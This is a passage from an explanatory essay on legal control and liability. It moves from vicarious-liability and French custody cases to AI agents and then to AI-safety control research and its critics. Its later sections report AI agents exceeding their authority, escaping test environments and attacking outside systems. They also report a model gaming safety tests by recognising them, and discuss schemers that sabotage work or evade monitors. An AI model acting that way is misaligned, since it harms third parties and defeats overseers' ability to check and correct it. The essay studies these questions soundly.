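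The Supreme Court reversed this decision. Dr Bates had other patients and clients, earned a fee for each report and was free to refuse an examination. Barclays chose the questions it wanted him to answer, but a company does much the same with its auditors or window cleaners. He was in business on his own account despite the bank's control over what he did.

The High Court of Australia has gone further and refused to extend vicarious liability beyond employment. *Bird v DP (a pseudonym)* (2024) concerned a priest who had abused a five-year-old boy in 1971 during pastoral visits to the boy's home. The trial judge found that church rules gave the bishop control over the priest "at least as great as, if not greater than," an employer's. The diocese also provided the priest's livelihood and could remove him from the parish. Two lower courts held the diocese vicariously liable, but the High Court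 overturned their decisions because the priest was not an employee.

Five of the seven judges said in a joint judgment that terms such as "control" suggest fault and do not belong in a doctrine that makes one person liable for another's wrong without fault. They also feared that extending the doctrine to relationships "akin to employment" would make the law unpredictable, and thought any change should be left to legislatures. By contrast, *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2025) reports that courts in Canada, New Zealand, England, Ireland and Singapore accept such relationships. Giliker (2025), in *Caging the Bird*, calls the result a "radical split".

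The boy's lawyers also tried to argue that the diocese had breached a duty of its own, but the High Court refused to consider this because they had not raised it at trial. A different claimant raised the argument in time, and in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) the High Court held another diocese directly liable, by five judges to two, for a priest's assault on a child in 1969 (Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2026).

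A *non-delegable duty* of this kind is a duty to ensure that reasonable care is taken, whoever does the work. K&L Gates' *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026) explains that it can cover deliberate wrongs by someone who is not an employee, if the institution had assumed responsibility for the child's safety and the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The court therefore looks at what the institution owed the child, and much less at its right to command the priest. It is unclear how many other victims this will help, because such duties depend heavily on the facts. Several Australian legislatures are considering changes to vicarious liability, according to the Law Society Journal.

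### Disobedience and revenge

A worker's disobedience does not usually end the employer's liability. In *Cox v Ministry of Justice* (2016), a catering manager in a prison told the prisoners working for her to stop until someone had cleared up some spilled rice. One of them carried on and dropped a heavy bag of rice on her back. The Supreme Court held the Ministry vicariously liable for his negligence. The prison had the right to control his work, and the manager had used that right to give a clear instruction, but he still injured her.

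An employer can be liable even for an employee's serious crime. In *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), the warden of a school boarding house had abused boys in his care. No employer would authorise this, but the school had entrusted the boys to him, and he abused them while he was supposed to be looking after them. The House of Lords held that the abuse was connected closely enough with his duties to make his employer liable.

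An employee's revenge against the employer can fall outside vicarious liability. The supermarket company Morrisons asked Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor, to send its payroll data to the company's external auditors. He did so, but he also kept a copy and put it online because he resented how the company had disciplined him months earlier. In 2020, the UK Supreme Court held that Morrisons was not vicariously liable to the employees whose details he had published, because he was pursuing a vendetta and not doing the company's business. Similarly, under the third Restatement in the United States, an employer is not vicariously liable for an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve any of the employer's purposes.

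Morrisons had the same right to direct Skelton on the day he published the data as on any other day, but it was not liable for the publication. A right of control can therefore exist without liability for the other person's acts. The exception also covers the insider who turns against the organisation, whom security staff worry about most.

In BXB, an elder of a Jehovah's Witnesses congregation raped a friend from the congregation at his home. The Supreme Court accepted that his relationship with the organisation was akin to employment, but held that he had not been acting as an elder at the time. The friendship might have ended earlier if he had not been an elder, but a causal link alone is not enough to make the organisation liable. Quarterly Medical Law Review's *The Supreme Court Examine Vicarious Liability for Rape* (2023) calls the results of such decisions harsh for claimants, who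 are often very vulnerable.

In each of these cases, the judges already knew what wrong had been committed. A lawyer can check in advance whether a right of control exists, and tax tribunals do so even when no one has been hurt. But nobody can say how closely a wrong is connected with the work until someone has committed it. The judges also did not need to estimate how likely the wrong had been. The decision in Cox would have been the same whether prisoners ignored the manager once a day or once in twenty years.

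### Why the employer should pay

Courts have never fully agreed on why the law makes an innocent employer pay. Lord Pearce said in 1965 that the doctrine had grown from "social convenience and rough justice". Lord Phillips gave five reasons in the Christian Brothers case: the employer is more likely to have the money to pay and to be insured; the employee was acting on the employer's behalf; the activity was probably part of the employer's business; the employer created the risk by assigning the work; and the employee was to some degree under the employer's control.

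Ability to pay explains why an injured person would want a second defendant, but not why that defendant should be the employer rather than a rich passer-by. In Cox, Lord Reed gave ability to pay and control equally little importance. He concentrated on the other three reasons, which Lord Burrows later combined into one: an organisation that benefits from the activities of someone integrated into it should bear the cost of the wrongs that person commits in the course of those activities.

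The most persuasive rationale is that a business should answer for the risks it creates for its own benefit. A company that profits from running fifty vans can expect some of them to hit people. This rationale explains the limits of the doctrine less well. Barclays created a risk when it sent teenagers to be examined alone at a doctor's house, and it benefited from the examinations, yet it was not liable. The rationale can explain that result only if Dr Bates was not "integrated" into the bank, and deciding who is integrated is nearly as hard as deciding who is an employee.

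The Supreme Court of Canada added deterrence as a rationale for this liability in *Bazley v Curry* (1999). An employer that expects to pay for its employees' wrongs will hire more carefully. Economists argue more generally that an employer liable only for its own carelessness needs to take only the precautions that a court could later identify as missing. One that pays in every case has a reason to look for further precautions or do less of the dangerous work. Lord Reed observed in 2017 that English courts have not relied on deterrence, and the High Court of Australia has repeatedly said that no fully satisfactory rationale has emerged.

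Of these rationales, only deterrence gives vicarious liability a direct role in preventing harm. Its effect depends on whether the employer knows what to change and has enough money for the threat of damages to matter. Deterrence would be weak for a disaster whose cost far exceeded the employer's assets.

### Control as a label

A common objection to the control test is that judges decide who ought to pay and then say that party had control. The cases give this a good deal of support. Hospitals are liable for surgeons whom their managers could not instruct, and a cook is still a household's employee even if the household has promised not to interfere with the cooking. The bishop in Bird had more control than most employers, but the diocese was not vicariously liable. When the control test no longer gave the outcome judges wanted, they changed the meaning of control from directing how people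 work to directing what they do.

If control were the basis of liability, the law would also hold too many people liable. In *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005), a worker installing air conditioning damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. The Court of Appeal held two firms vicariously liable for him, partly because both had been entitled to control what he was doing. In an online exchange with Tettenborn, a fellow lawyer, Stevens objected that this reasoning would make parents vicariously liable for their children. Parents have far more authority over a child than either firm had over the worker, but English law holds them liable only if they were careless themselves. Lord Justice Rix, one of the judges in *Viasystems*, preferred to ask whether the worker was so much a part of both businesses that both should answer for him, which avoids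 the problem with parents by largely abandoning control as the test.

The objection is mostly right, but control still has a modest use. Counsel's note on Cox, Devereux Chambers' *Vicarious liability even without employment* (2016), explains that control matters chiefly when it is absent and is not central to the issue. Someone over whom an organisation has no authority is unlikely to be its employee or anything like one. Control was also informative in Mersey Docks, where both firms had some connection with the driver and the Lords had to decide which of them could direct how he worked the crane. The test is reasonable as a threshold, or as a way to choose between two possible employers, but it is a poor measure of how much anyone could have done to prevent the harm.

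### The stolen car

In one form of liability under French law, actual power over a thing matters more than the right to it. Under what is now article 1242 of the Civil Code, people are liable for damage caused by things in their custody (*garde*). Since a 1930 decision about a lorry that injured a girl, custodians cannot escape liability by proving that they took care. They must show that the damage came from an outside cause they could neither foresee nor prevent.

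On Christmas Eve 1929, an unknown thief took a car in Nancy that Dr Franck had lent to his son. The thief ran over and killed a postman that night, and the postman's family sued Franck as the car's custodian. In 1936, the civil chamber of the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, ruled that Franck still had legal custody because he owned the car and a theft could not take away his rights. When the case came back in 1941, the court's combined chambers decided instead that Franck had been deprived of the "use, direction and control" of the car, so custody had passed to the thief.

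These three words are still the French definition of custody. Courts presume that the owner has custody, so the owner must prove that it passed to someone else. Unlike the right of control in Mersey Docks or White v Troutbeck, custody ends when a person loses the actual power to direct the thing, even if they keep every legal right to it. Custody is therefore closer to what an engineer means by control. The same reasoning could apply to other stolen property, including a copy of an AI model.

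The drawback is that the person with actual power may be impossible to find or unable to pay. The postman's family could not sue a thief whom nobody had identified. France dealt with part of this problem separately in 1951, when it set up a fund to compensate people injured by unknown or uninsured drivers.

Custody doesn't require any understanding of the thing. In 1984, the Court of Cassation held that a three-year-old boy who fell and injured a playmate's eye with a stick had the use, direction and control of the stick. The boy didn't have it under control in the ordinary sense, so the French test can also end up describing a court's conclusion rather than helping the court reach it.

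The control test is hardest to apply to things that cause damage from within. In a 1956 case, oxygen cylinders exploded when a carrier delivered them. A lower court held the carrier liable as their custodian because it was handling them at the time. The Court of Cassation set that decision aside because the lower court had not asked whether the carrier could check and control what was inside. Lawyers have since distinguished custody of a thing's behaviour, which passes to whoever is using it, from custody of its structure, which can stay with the manufacturer. The distinction is useful for any product whose user decides what to do with it but cannot inspect or change its inner workings.

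## Who controls an AI agent in law

Like the carrier with the oxygen cylinders, the company with the invoice agent cannot check or control what is inside the thing it uses. Suppose the agent logs in to a supplier's computer system to correct a duplicate invoice and wipes the supplier's order records. If a clerk had carelessly done this, the supplier could probably make the company pay, however well the company had trained the clerk. It is much less clear whom the supplier can sue when software does it.

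### Software is not an employee

Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by another person, and an AI agent is not a legal person. It owes no duty of care that it could breach, so it commits no wrong for which the company could be vicariously liable. Software also cannot agree to act for the company, as the American Law Institute's third Restatement of Agency requires of an agent. Comment e to section 1.04 states that a computer program cannot be an agent or a principal. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and if one malfunctions in a way that nobody expected, the legal consequences are the same as for any other faulty tool.

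So the supplier has to prove something else, for example that the company was careless in letting the agent delete another firm's records, or that the developer sold a defective product. If both took reasonable care, the supplier may get nothing. A company could therefore reduce its liability by replacing its clerks with software that makes the same mistakes.

A legislature could close this gap by making companies liable for software whenever they would be liable for an employee who did the same thing. It would still have to decide which company should be liable, because no single company has all the control over an AI agent that an employer has over an employee.

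### Developer, deployer and user

| Party | What it decides | What it usually cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | How the model behaves, through training and updates | Judge whether a particular customer's task is going well |
| Deployer | Which accounts, files and tools the agent can use, and who watches it | Inspect or retrain the model |
| User | What task the agent should do | Foresee the steps the agent will take |

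The company is the deployer of the invoice agent, and the user is whoever in its finance department types the instructions. The user of a shopping assistant is a member of the public.

The developer of an AI agent, the company that deploys it and the manager who instructs it may all contribute to the same accident. For example, an agent might delete a supplier's records because the developer's latest update made it more likely to remove duplicates, the company gave it permission to delete records, and a manager told it to clear every discrepancy by Friday. The records would still exist if any one of the three had acted differently.

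The older legal tests give conflicting answers about who controls an AI agent. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) says that in many tasks the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". The nineteenth-century test for an employer depended on control of the "how", so under it the user is like a customer who hires a contractor. The modern English test concerns the "what", which would put the user in control. The reasoning in *Mersey Docks* might point to the developer, because the harbour board in that case lent out its crane driver but kept authority over how he worked. But the board had lent one driver to one firm, whereas a developer may supply the same model to millions of users and know nothing about most of their tasks.

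Yao would look for the step at which the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. One example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. For Yao, the crucial question is whether the sponsorship was part of a plan that Heyneman shared or something the agent chose without asking him. A court could find out from the log of their interaction.

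When an agent drifts away from any plan its user could have endorsed, Yao compares it to an employee on a "frolic", a personal detour for which the employer is not liable. Yao combines this with strict product liability, under which a manufacturer pays for a defect without proof of carelessness. Without it, the victim would have nobody to sue, because software, unlike an employee, cannot be held liable itself. A misaligned agent that turned against its company would resemble the Morrisons auditor, who had a vendetta against his employer, and the company could escape liability as Morrisons did.

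Yao's method also depends on the log. The developer or the deployer usually keeps it, and either may be the defendant.

Soh (2021), in *Towards a Control-Centric Account of Tort Liability for Automated Vehicles*, defines legal control as influence over a risk instead of over a physical object. The manufacturer, software developer, fleet operator and user of a driverless car all help to create the risk of an accident, so they all have some control, and the law doesn't have to choose a single controller. This describes AI agents well, but a victim might have to sue several companies and wait while they argue about their shares of the liability. Soh also describes a simpler rule, preferred by Australia's National Transport Commission, under which the company that certifies a car's automated driving system counts as being in control whenever the system is engaged. "Control" is again only a label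 under this rule, but everyone knows before an accident who will have it.

### Agency law as a model

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, agree that AI agents are software and do not want courts to apply agency law to them directly. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid, such as agents exceeding their authority or acting disloyally, and look for ways to prevent each harm by engineering. This is constraint enforcement, with the constraints drawn from agency law. They rely heavily on application programming interfaces (APIs), the fixed sets of requests that one program will accept from another. For example, a restaurant's ordering software could refuse any agent's order for a thousand pizzas. Desai and Riedl say such limits are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on human agents.

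They also think developers should train agents to be loyal to their users, a duty they find missing from computer science's theory of agents. They want agents to explain themselves, sometimes before acting, so that users can prevent or correct mistakes.

Relying on APIs is a problem because an agent may not use them. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's first agent, Operator, typed, clicked and scrolled in a web browser much as a person would. A website cannot apply special limits to agents if it cannot tell them from its human customers.

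Kolt also starts from agency law, but combines it with the economics of delegation. An employer often knows less about the work than the employee does, has to leave some decisions to them, can't be sure of their loyalty, and may find that they have passed the work to someone else. People who use AI agents face all four problems. Employers manage these problems with incentives, monitoring and penalties, which Kolt thinks might not work on systems that act at enormous speed and scale and make decisions nobody can interpret. Agency law therefore seems better at identifying what could go wrong with an AI agent than at preventing it. Kolt concludes that governing these agents will take new legal and technical infrastructure.

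Agency law also tends to look for one principal whose instructions the agent follows. *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* (Lee, 2025) argues that this overlooks developers, who have "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over agents that are supposedly acting for their users. The invoice agent's developer, for instance, decides through training which of the company's instructions the agent will refuse. Lee finds that agency law lacks adequate tools for dealing with such developers, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

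An AI developer may be able to change the behaviour of every customer's agent overnight. That would be a reason to call the developer a principal, even though nobody calls the manufacturer of a lathe one. Every toolmaker influences what its customers can do, but the manufacturer can't change the lathe after selling it.

### Manufacturer's control

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) uses an economic analysis to argue that AI mostly resembles traditional products and that targeted changes to existing law would be enough. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, for example, but courts already face a similar difficulty when a patient might have got worse even with proper treatment. Herbosch would also classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. This would help victims in the United States, where courts generally hold manufacturers strictly liable for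 manufacturing defects but judge designs by whether they were reasonable.

For Herbosch, the harder cases are very complex systems and those whose benefits go largely to people who don't pay for them. A developer that bears all the harm from such a system but collects only part of the benefit may decide not to release it, even if it would do more good than harm. Herbosch limited the analysis to existing and foreseeable systems that perform specific tasks, a description that no longer fits the leading agents.

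The European Union has also chosen product law. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product was put into circulation. The new directive removes this defence for defects caused by software, by an update, or by the lack of an update needed for safety, provided that these were within the "manufacturer's control".

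A manufacturer has this control if it changes the product, authorises someone else to change it, or is merely able to supply updates. As with an employer's right of control, the ability counts even if the manufacturer never uses it. But it is a practical ability rather than a legal authority, so it is closer to the custody of a thing's structure in French law. A developer that sent out an unsafe update to an AI agent, or left a dangerous flaw unrepaired, could not defend itself by showing that the agent worked well when it was sold.

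This definition gives developers a reason to give up the ability to update their products, which would make them less safe. The effect is probably small for now, because many developers run their models on their own servers and could hardly give up the ability to change them.

The directive has larger gaps. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, not for purely financial loss. The supplier whose records the agent wiped could not use it, nor could a company whose agent had paid a fraudster. By default, a manufacturer is also not liable if scientific and technical knowledge was never advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. A developer might well make that argument about a misaligned agent, since misalignment is hard to detect.

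### Air Canada, Workday and Perplexity

Courts have mostly asked who did the particular act a law forbids, rather than who controls an AI system in general, and their answers have varied with the law.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the deployer responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. The airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, contrary to another page of the airline's website. Air Canada denied liability, in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. It did not need to treat the chatbot as an employee, because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline had been careless about the website's accuracy.

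California has since passed a law, AB 316, that bars a similar argument. According to Yao, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on the system's autonomy by itself as a defence. The law does not determine how defendants should divide the blame.

In *Mobley v Workday*, Derek Mobley sued a software vendor, Workday, for discrimination on grounds of race, age and disability. He had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and was rejected every time. In July 2024, a federal judge in California allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The agent in this theory is the company, not its software, so the Restatement's objection to software agents does not arise. The ruling did not decide whether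 the software had discriminated against anyone.

In *Amazon v Perplexity*, an appeals court treated an AI agent's access to a website as the user's. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon obtained an injunction against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) quotes the opinion. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the ruling was still in place in September.

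Perplexity had considerable control over the shopping. According to a passage of the opinion in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The user decided what to do, and Perplexity's servers determined how to do it. The court still attributed the access to the user. This benefits developers, but users might now be the ones breaking the law if an agent accesses something it shouldn't.

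The ruling may be narrow. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes the question as one of first impression, which the court decided on the facts presented. Those facts included a person who had told the assistant to shop on Amazon, so the reasoning is of little help with an agent that breaks into a computer nobody told it to visit.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over such a case on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked another AI company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and misled the public about this. It describes a broad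 duty for companies that develop such models, which, like any business, must do so "safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law".

Bonta wants to hold OpenAI liable because it lacked control over its agents, whereas an employer is liable partly because it has control over the employee. The complaint cites an admission by OpenAI that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The alleged wrong is OpenAI's own decision to run the agents under those conditions, so Bonta does not have to treat them as employees or show that anyone could have directed them during the attack. This avoids the main obstacle to vicarious liability, but the state has to prove what OpenAI knew and did.

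OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices it is suing over, and asks for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it might count them differently. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter much more. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition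 Law* (2026), which the fund and three other groups brought against five AI companies in the same month, likewise seeks an injunction.

If either suit succeeds, a judge could set safety conditions for AI development. Like a regulator's conditions, these would apply before the next accident, but they would exist only because an earlier accident had led to a lawsuit. They would also bind only the companies in the case.

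### Liability in place of approval

Governments could rely on liability instead of requiring developers to show anything before release. Deterrence could work well because a developer usually knows more about its agents than a regulator does. Developers would have to think about every kind of harm, including those that no rule mentions, and could release harmless products without waiting for permission.

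Insurance could make liability work better. An insurer that covers many invoice agents would soon learn which ones lose money. It could charge less to companies whose bank holds payments for a day, and refuse to cover an agent that can edit its own list of approved accounts. Losses from this kind of agent are frequent enough to estimate and small enough to pay, so liability and insurance could probably achieve most of what a licence would.

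In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability works and when it fails. It works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it avoids the cost of supervising companies that never hurt anyone. It works badly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay, or when the company is likely to escape being sued. AI developers know more than regulators, but the most serious harms that people fear from AI meet both conditions for failure.

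Suppose a developer has assets of $10 billion, and its new model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so a safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million would be well worth it for society. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, however much a court awards. Its own expected loss is therefore only $10 million, and it saves money by leaving the safeguard out.

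A law requiring insurance could correct this, but only if the developer and its insurers together stood to lose more than $100 billion. The insurers would also need a way to estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened, without past claims to learn from.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around the limit on what companies can pay. If an AI system caused a modest accident that could easily have been a disaster, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that the developer had risked. Developers would then pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe could bankrupt them or stop the courts from functioning. However, judges would have to estimate the same unknown probabilities as the insurers, and American constitutional law restricts how far punitive damages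 can exceed the actual harm. The proposal also depends on small accidents happening first, and a scheming agent might cause none until it could do serious damage.

Approval before release has weaknesses too. Regulators approved the Boeing 737 MAX, and an AI regulator could be just as wrong about a model that its developer understood better. Governments can combine approval with liability. American nuclear power stations need a licence, and their operators must also carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than the insurance covers. Britain requires authorisation for self-driving cars and, as Soh notes, makes insurers strictly liable for accidents those cars cause.

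## Control in AI safety: limiting harm from a system that may resist

A court can make a company pay for what its AI agent did, but only after the damage is done. AI safety researchers who write about control want to prevent the damage, even if the agent is deliberately trying to cause it.

A system is under *adversarial control* if the safeguards around it prevent unacceptable harm even when the system is misaligned and works against them. The definition comes from *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, a 2024 essay by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of the non-profit Redwood Research, who simply call it "control". Like the water tank example, it considers the worst case, but here the disturbance can plan.

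This sense of control fills most of the six blanks. The controller is whoever runs the safeguards, usually the developer or the deployer. The outcomes are unacceptable ones, such as a model copying itself out of the company's servers or hacking its data centre. The disturbances include the system's best efforts to cause them. The reliability is a small probability of failure, though somebody still has to choose the figure. The claim lasts until people first catch the system trying to cause a catastrophe. Redwood Research counts catching it as a success, because developers would then be much more likely to shut the system down until they had a credible solution.

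That expectation looks optimistic now. OpenAI has admitted many times that it lost control of agents in testing, yet it is still developing new models. Those agents may not have been scheming, but evidence of scheming could be just as open to dispute.

A system can be controlled without being obedient or useful. A model that its developer has switched off, for example, meets the definition. The practical difficulty is keeping the risk low while getting valuable work out of the system.

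### Control and alignment

Alignment concerns what a system tries to do, while adversarial control concerns what harm it could do if it tried. If the invoice agent tries to pay a fraudster but the bank's approved list blocks the payment, the agent is misaligned but controlled with respect to that outcome. An honest agent with unrestricted access to the company's account is aligned but not controlled, so the company is safe only while the agent stays honest.

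Greenblatt and Shlegeris compare this to how companies protect themselves against their own staff. A large company can't ensure that none of its employees is hostile, so a serious security team tries to keep the company safe even if some of them are. Morrisons, for example, gave its payroll data to an auditor with a grudge. A team following this principle would have asked beforehand how much data any single auditor could copy.

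A scheming system can cause a catastrophe only if the developer has failed at both alignment and control. Something like this double failure happened on a smaller scale in 2026, although nobody has shown that the models were scheming. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfigured test environment gave them internet access. The British government's AI Security Institute reported a similar incident in August, in a test where it had deliberately given the model internet access. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A properly sealed test environment would have contained the models in the first three incidents whatever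 their motives, and better-motivated models would have left the real systems alone even with internet access.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly divided the ways of making a very capable AI safe into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Adversarial control is closer to capability control, but capability control is a class of methods, while adversarial control is a property that a set of methods may have. For example, keeping a system on a computer with no network connection is capability control even if the system can easily get out, but it provides adversarial control only if the system can't. Bostrom also counted incentives, such as rewards for cooperation, as capability control. Incentives work only if the system wants the reward, so a developer who makes no assumptions about its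 motives can't rely on them.

### The argument for control

The case for adversarial control has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can yet verify that an AI system is aligned.
2. People can set an upper limit on the harm that a system could cause in a particular setting, whatever it wants.
3. If that limit is low enough, a developer can therefore justify deploying the system without trusting its motives.

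The conclusion also depends on the limit covering every kind of harm that matters. A limit on how much money the invoice agent can steal does not justify deploying the agent if it can also publish the company's bank details.

### Whether anyone can verify alignment

Anything a model does in a test might be an attempt to appear aligned. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, discusses an example from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The measured rate of misalignment had dropped to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers at Anthropic partly suppressed this recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

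The example supports the first premise, since the test score alone would have been badly wrong. It also shows that the premise may not stay true, because the researchers found the error by examining the model's internal activity. They still couldn't be sure that 8% was the true rate, because they had removed only part of the problem.

Developers do argue that their models are probably aligned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) claims that severe misalignment that is present across many situations and unknown to the company is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It also claims that these models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight without anyone noticing. The first claim depends partly on the second, because never having seen severe misalignment is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. Even an argument for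 alignment may therefore rest on a limit to what the model can do, and Anthropic acknowledges that covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes.

### Whether anyone can limit the harm

Sometimes the setting limits the harm a system can do. Suppose the bank caps the invoice agent's payments at £20,000 a day. Every fifth day, an accountant compares all the payments with the warehouse's delivery records and suspends the agent if they don't match. However clever the agent is, it can lose the company at most £100,000 before the accountant stops it, as long as it can't change the cap or falsify the records.

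In other cases the limit comes from what the model cannot do. Many developers already run *dangerous-capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could cause serious harm without safeguards. Redwood Research proposes *control evaluations*, which test whether the model could do so with the safeguards in place. A team plays the role of a hostile model, looks for weaknesses in the safeguards and estimates how likely an unacceptable outcome would be. The estimate is an upper limit only if the team is at least as good at finding weaknesses as the model would be.

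Greenblatt and Shlegeris give several reasons the team might do better than the model. Its members can work together for months and learn from their failures, while a model that fails once may be caught. The model may also know little about the safeguards. These are good reasons to expect a useful estimate, but they don't make it precise. If a control evaluation found that a scheming model had less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would put the real chance at about 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself might have gone wrong.

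These figures assume that the model is scheming. If the chance of that is 10%, the overall risk of a catastrophe by this route is between 0.5% and 2%, compared with 0.1% if the 1% is taken at face value. Few industries would accept even a 0.5% risk, which means a catastrophe in one of every 200 deployments. The second premise is therefore most convincing when the setting provides most of the protection, as with the bank's cap, or when the worst possible harm is modest.

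### Leike's objection

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, disputes the second premise in *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*. How much safety a safeguard adds depends on how hard it would be for the model to defeat it. To judge that, testers need to draw out the model's full ability, which is called *elicitation*. A model may do badly in a test because it can't do the task, because the testers haven't found the right way to get it to try, or because it is holding back. Leike argues that nobody understands elicitation well enough to tell how large the safety margin is, and that it might be very small.

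He concedes that testers have some advantages. They only have to estimate the model's ability to defeat the safeguards, which may be easier than making the model trustworthy, and in some tests success is easy to recognise. He is more worried about tasks such as research, where sabotage might look like an ordinary mistake and testers might not think of everything a model could do.

Leike finds safeguards worthwhile as extra protection in case a model is less aligned than its developer thinks, but he doubts that they can justify using a model the developer already knows isn't aligned well enough. He thus rejects the conclusion of the argument for control but accepts most of the practical measures its supporters recommend. He also wrote that models did not yet pose much misalignment risk, so control added little value at the time. The incidents of 2026 have made that part of his case much weaker.

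The correction from 1% to between 5% and 20% already allows for the difficulty Leike describes, though it is a guess. A commenter on Leike's post suggested also giving the model advantages during the test that it would not have in use, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry several times the expected load. Giving the model these advantages helps if testers underestimate how good it is at an approach they considered, but does little about an approach nobody considered.

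Greenblatt and Shlegeris also think that alignment is much harder to evaluate than control. This seems right for now, because testers who can't tell whether a model has shown its full ability will have at least as much trouble telling whether it has shown its real aims. That makes control the better of the two options, but both are uncertain, and the developer can also choose not to deploy the model.

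The objection is more damaging for some deployments than for others. The £100,000 limit would still hold if testers seriously underestimated the invoice agent's ability, as long as the agent could not break into the bank or deceive the accountant. For an agent that does safety research, control depends almost entirely on how well the agent could hide a deliberate error, which is the ability Leike says testers are worst at measuring.

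### Wentworth's objection

In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, objects that even perfect control would not address the main dangers. In his simplified model, the first AI systems that can transform research are roughly as capable as people, and later systems are far more capable. He expects the later systems to kill or permanently disempower everyone unless somebody has first solved some hard technical problems. Supporters of control hope that the earlier systems will help to solve them.

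Wentworth thinks disaster is most likely to come from a mistake, not from scheming. An earlier system produces a solution that looks good but is wrong, and the developer can't safely test it, because a real test would require building the more dangerous system. The developer trusts the solution and builds that system. Safeguards against deliberate subversion would not prevent this, so Wentworth concludes that control research has little effect on the total risk.

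Shlegeris replied that Wentworth had described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but he was not convinced that control should therefore receive less than about 20% of safety research effort. He thought it clearly worthwhile to stop scheming systems from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale, and he pointed out that the same safeguards reduce some dangers that don't involve scheming. He admitted that he had not justified a numerical estimate of how much control matters. About eight months later, Wentworth commented that they had identified their real disagreement but had not argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming in the earlier systems to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

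Their dispute is about how to divide research effort, and Wentworth's argument is a weaker objection to requiring control of a particular system. He considers 2% to 20% a sensible range for the probability that early systems scheme successfully. A regulator could hardly ignore a risk of that size on the grounds that a later system might pose a greater one.

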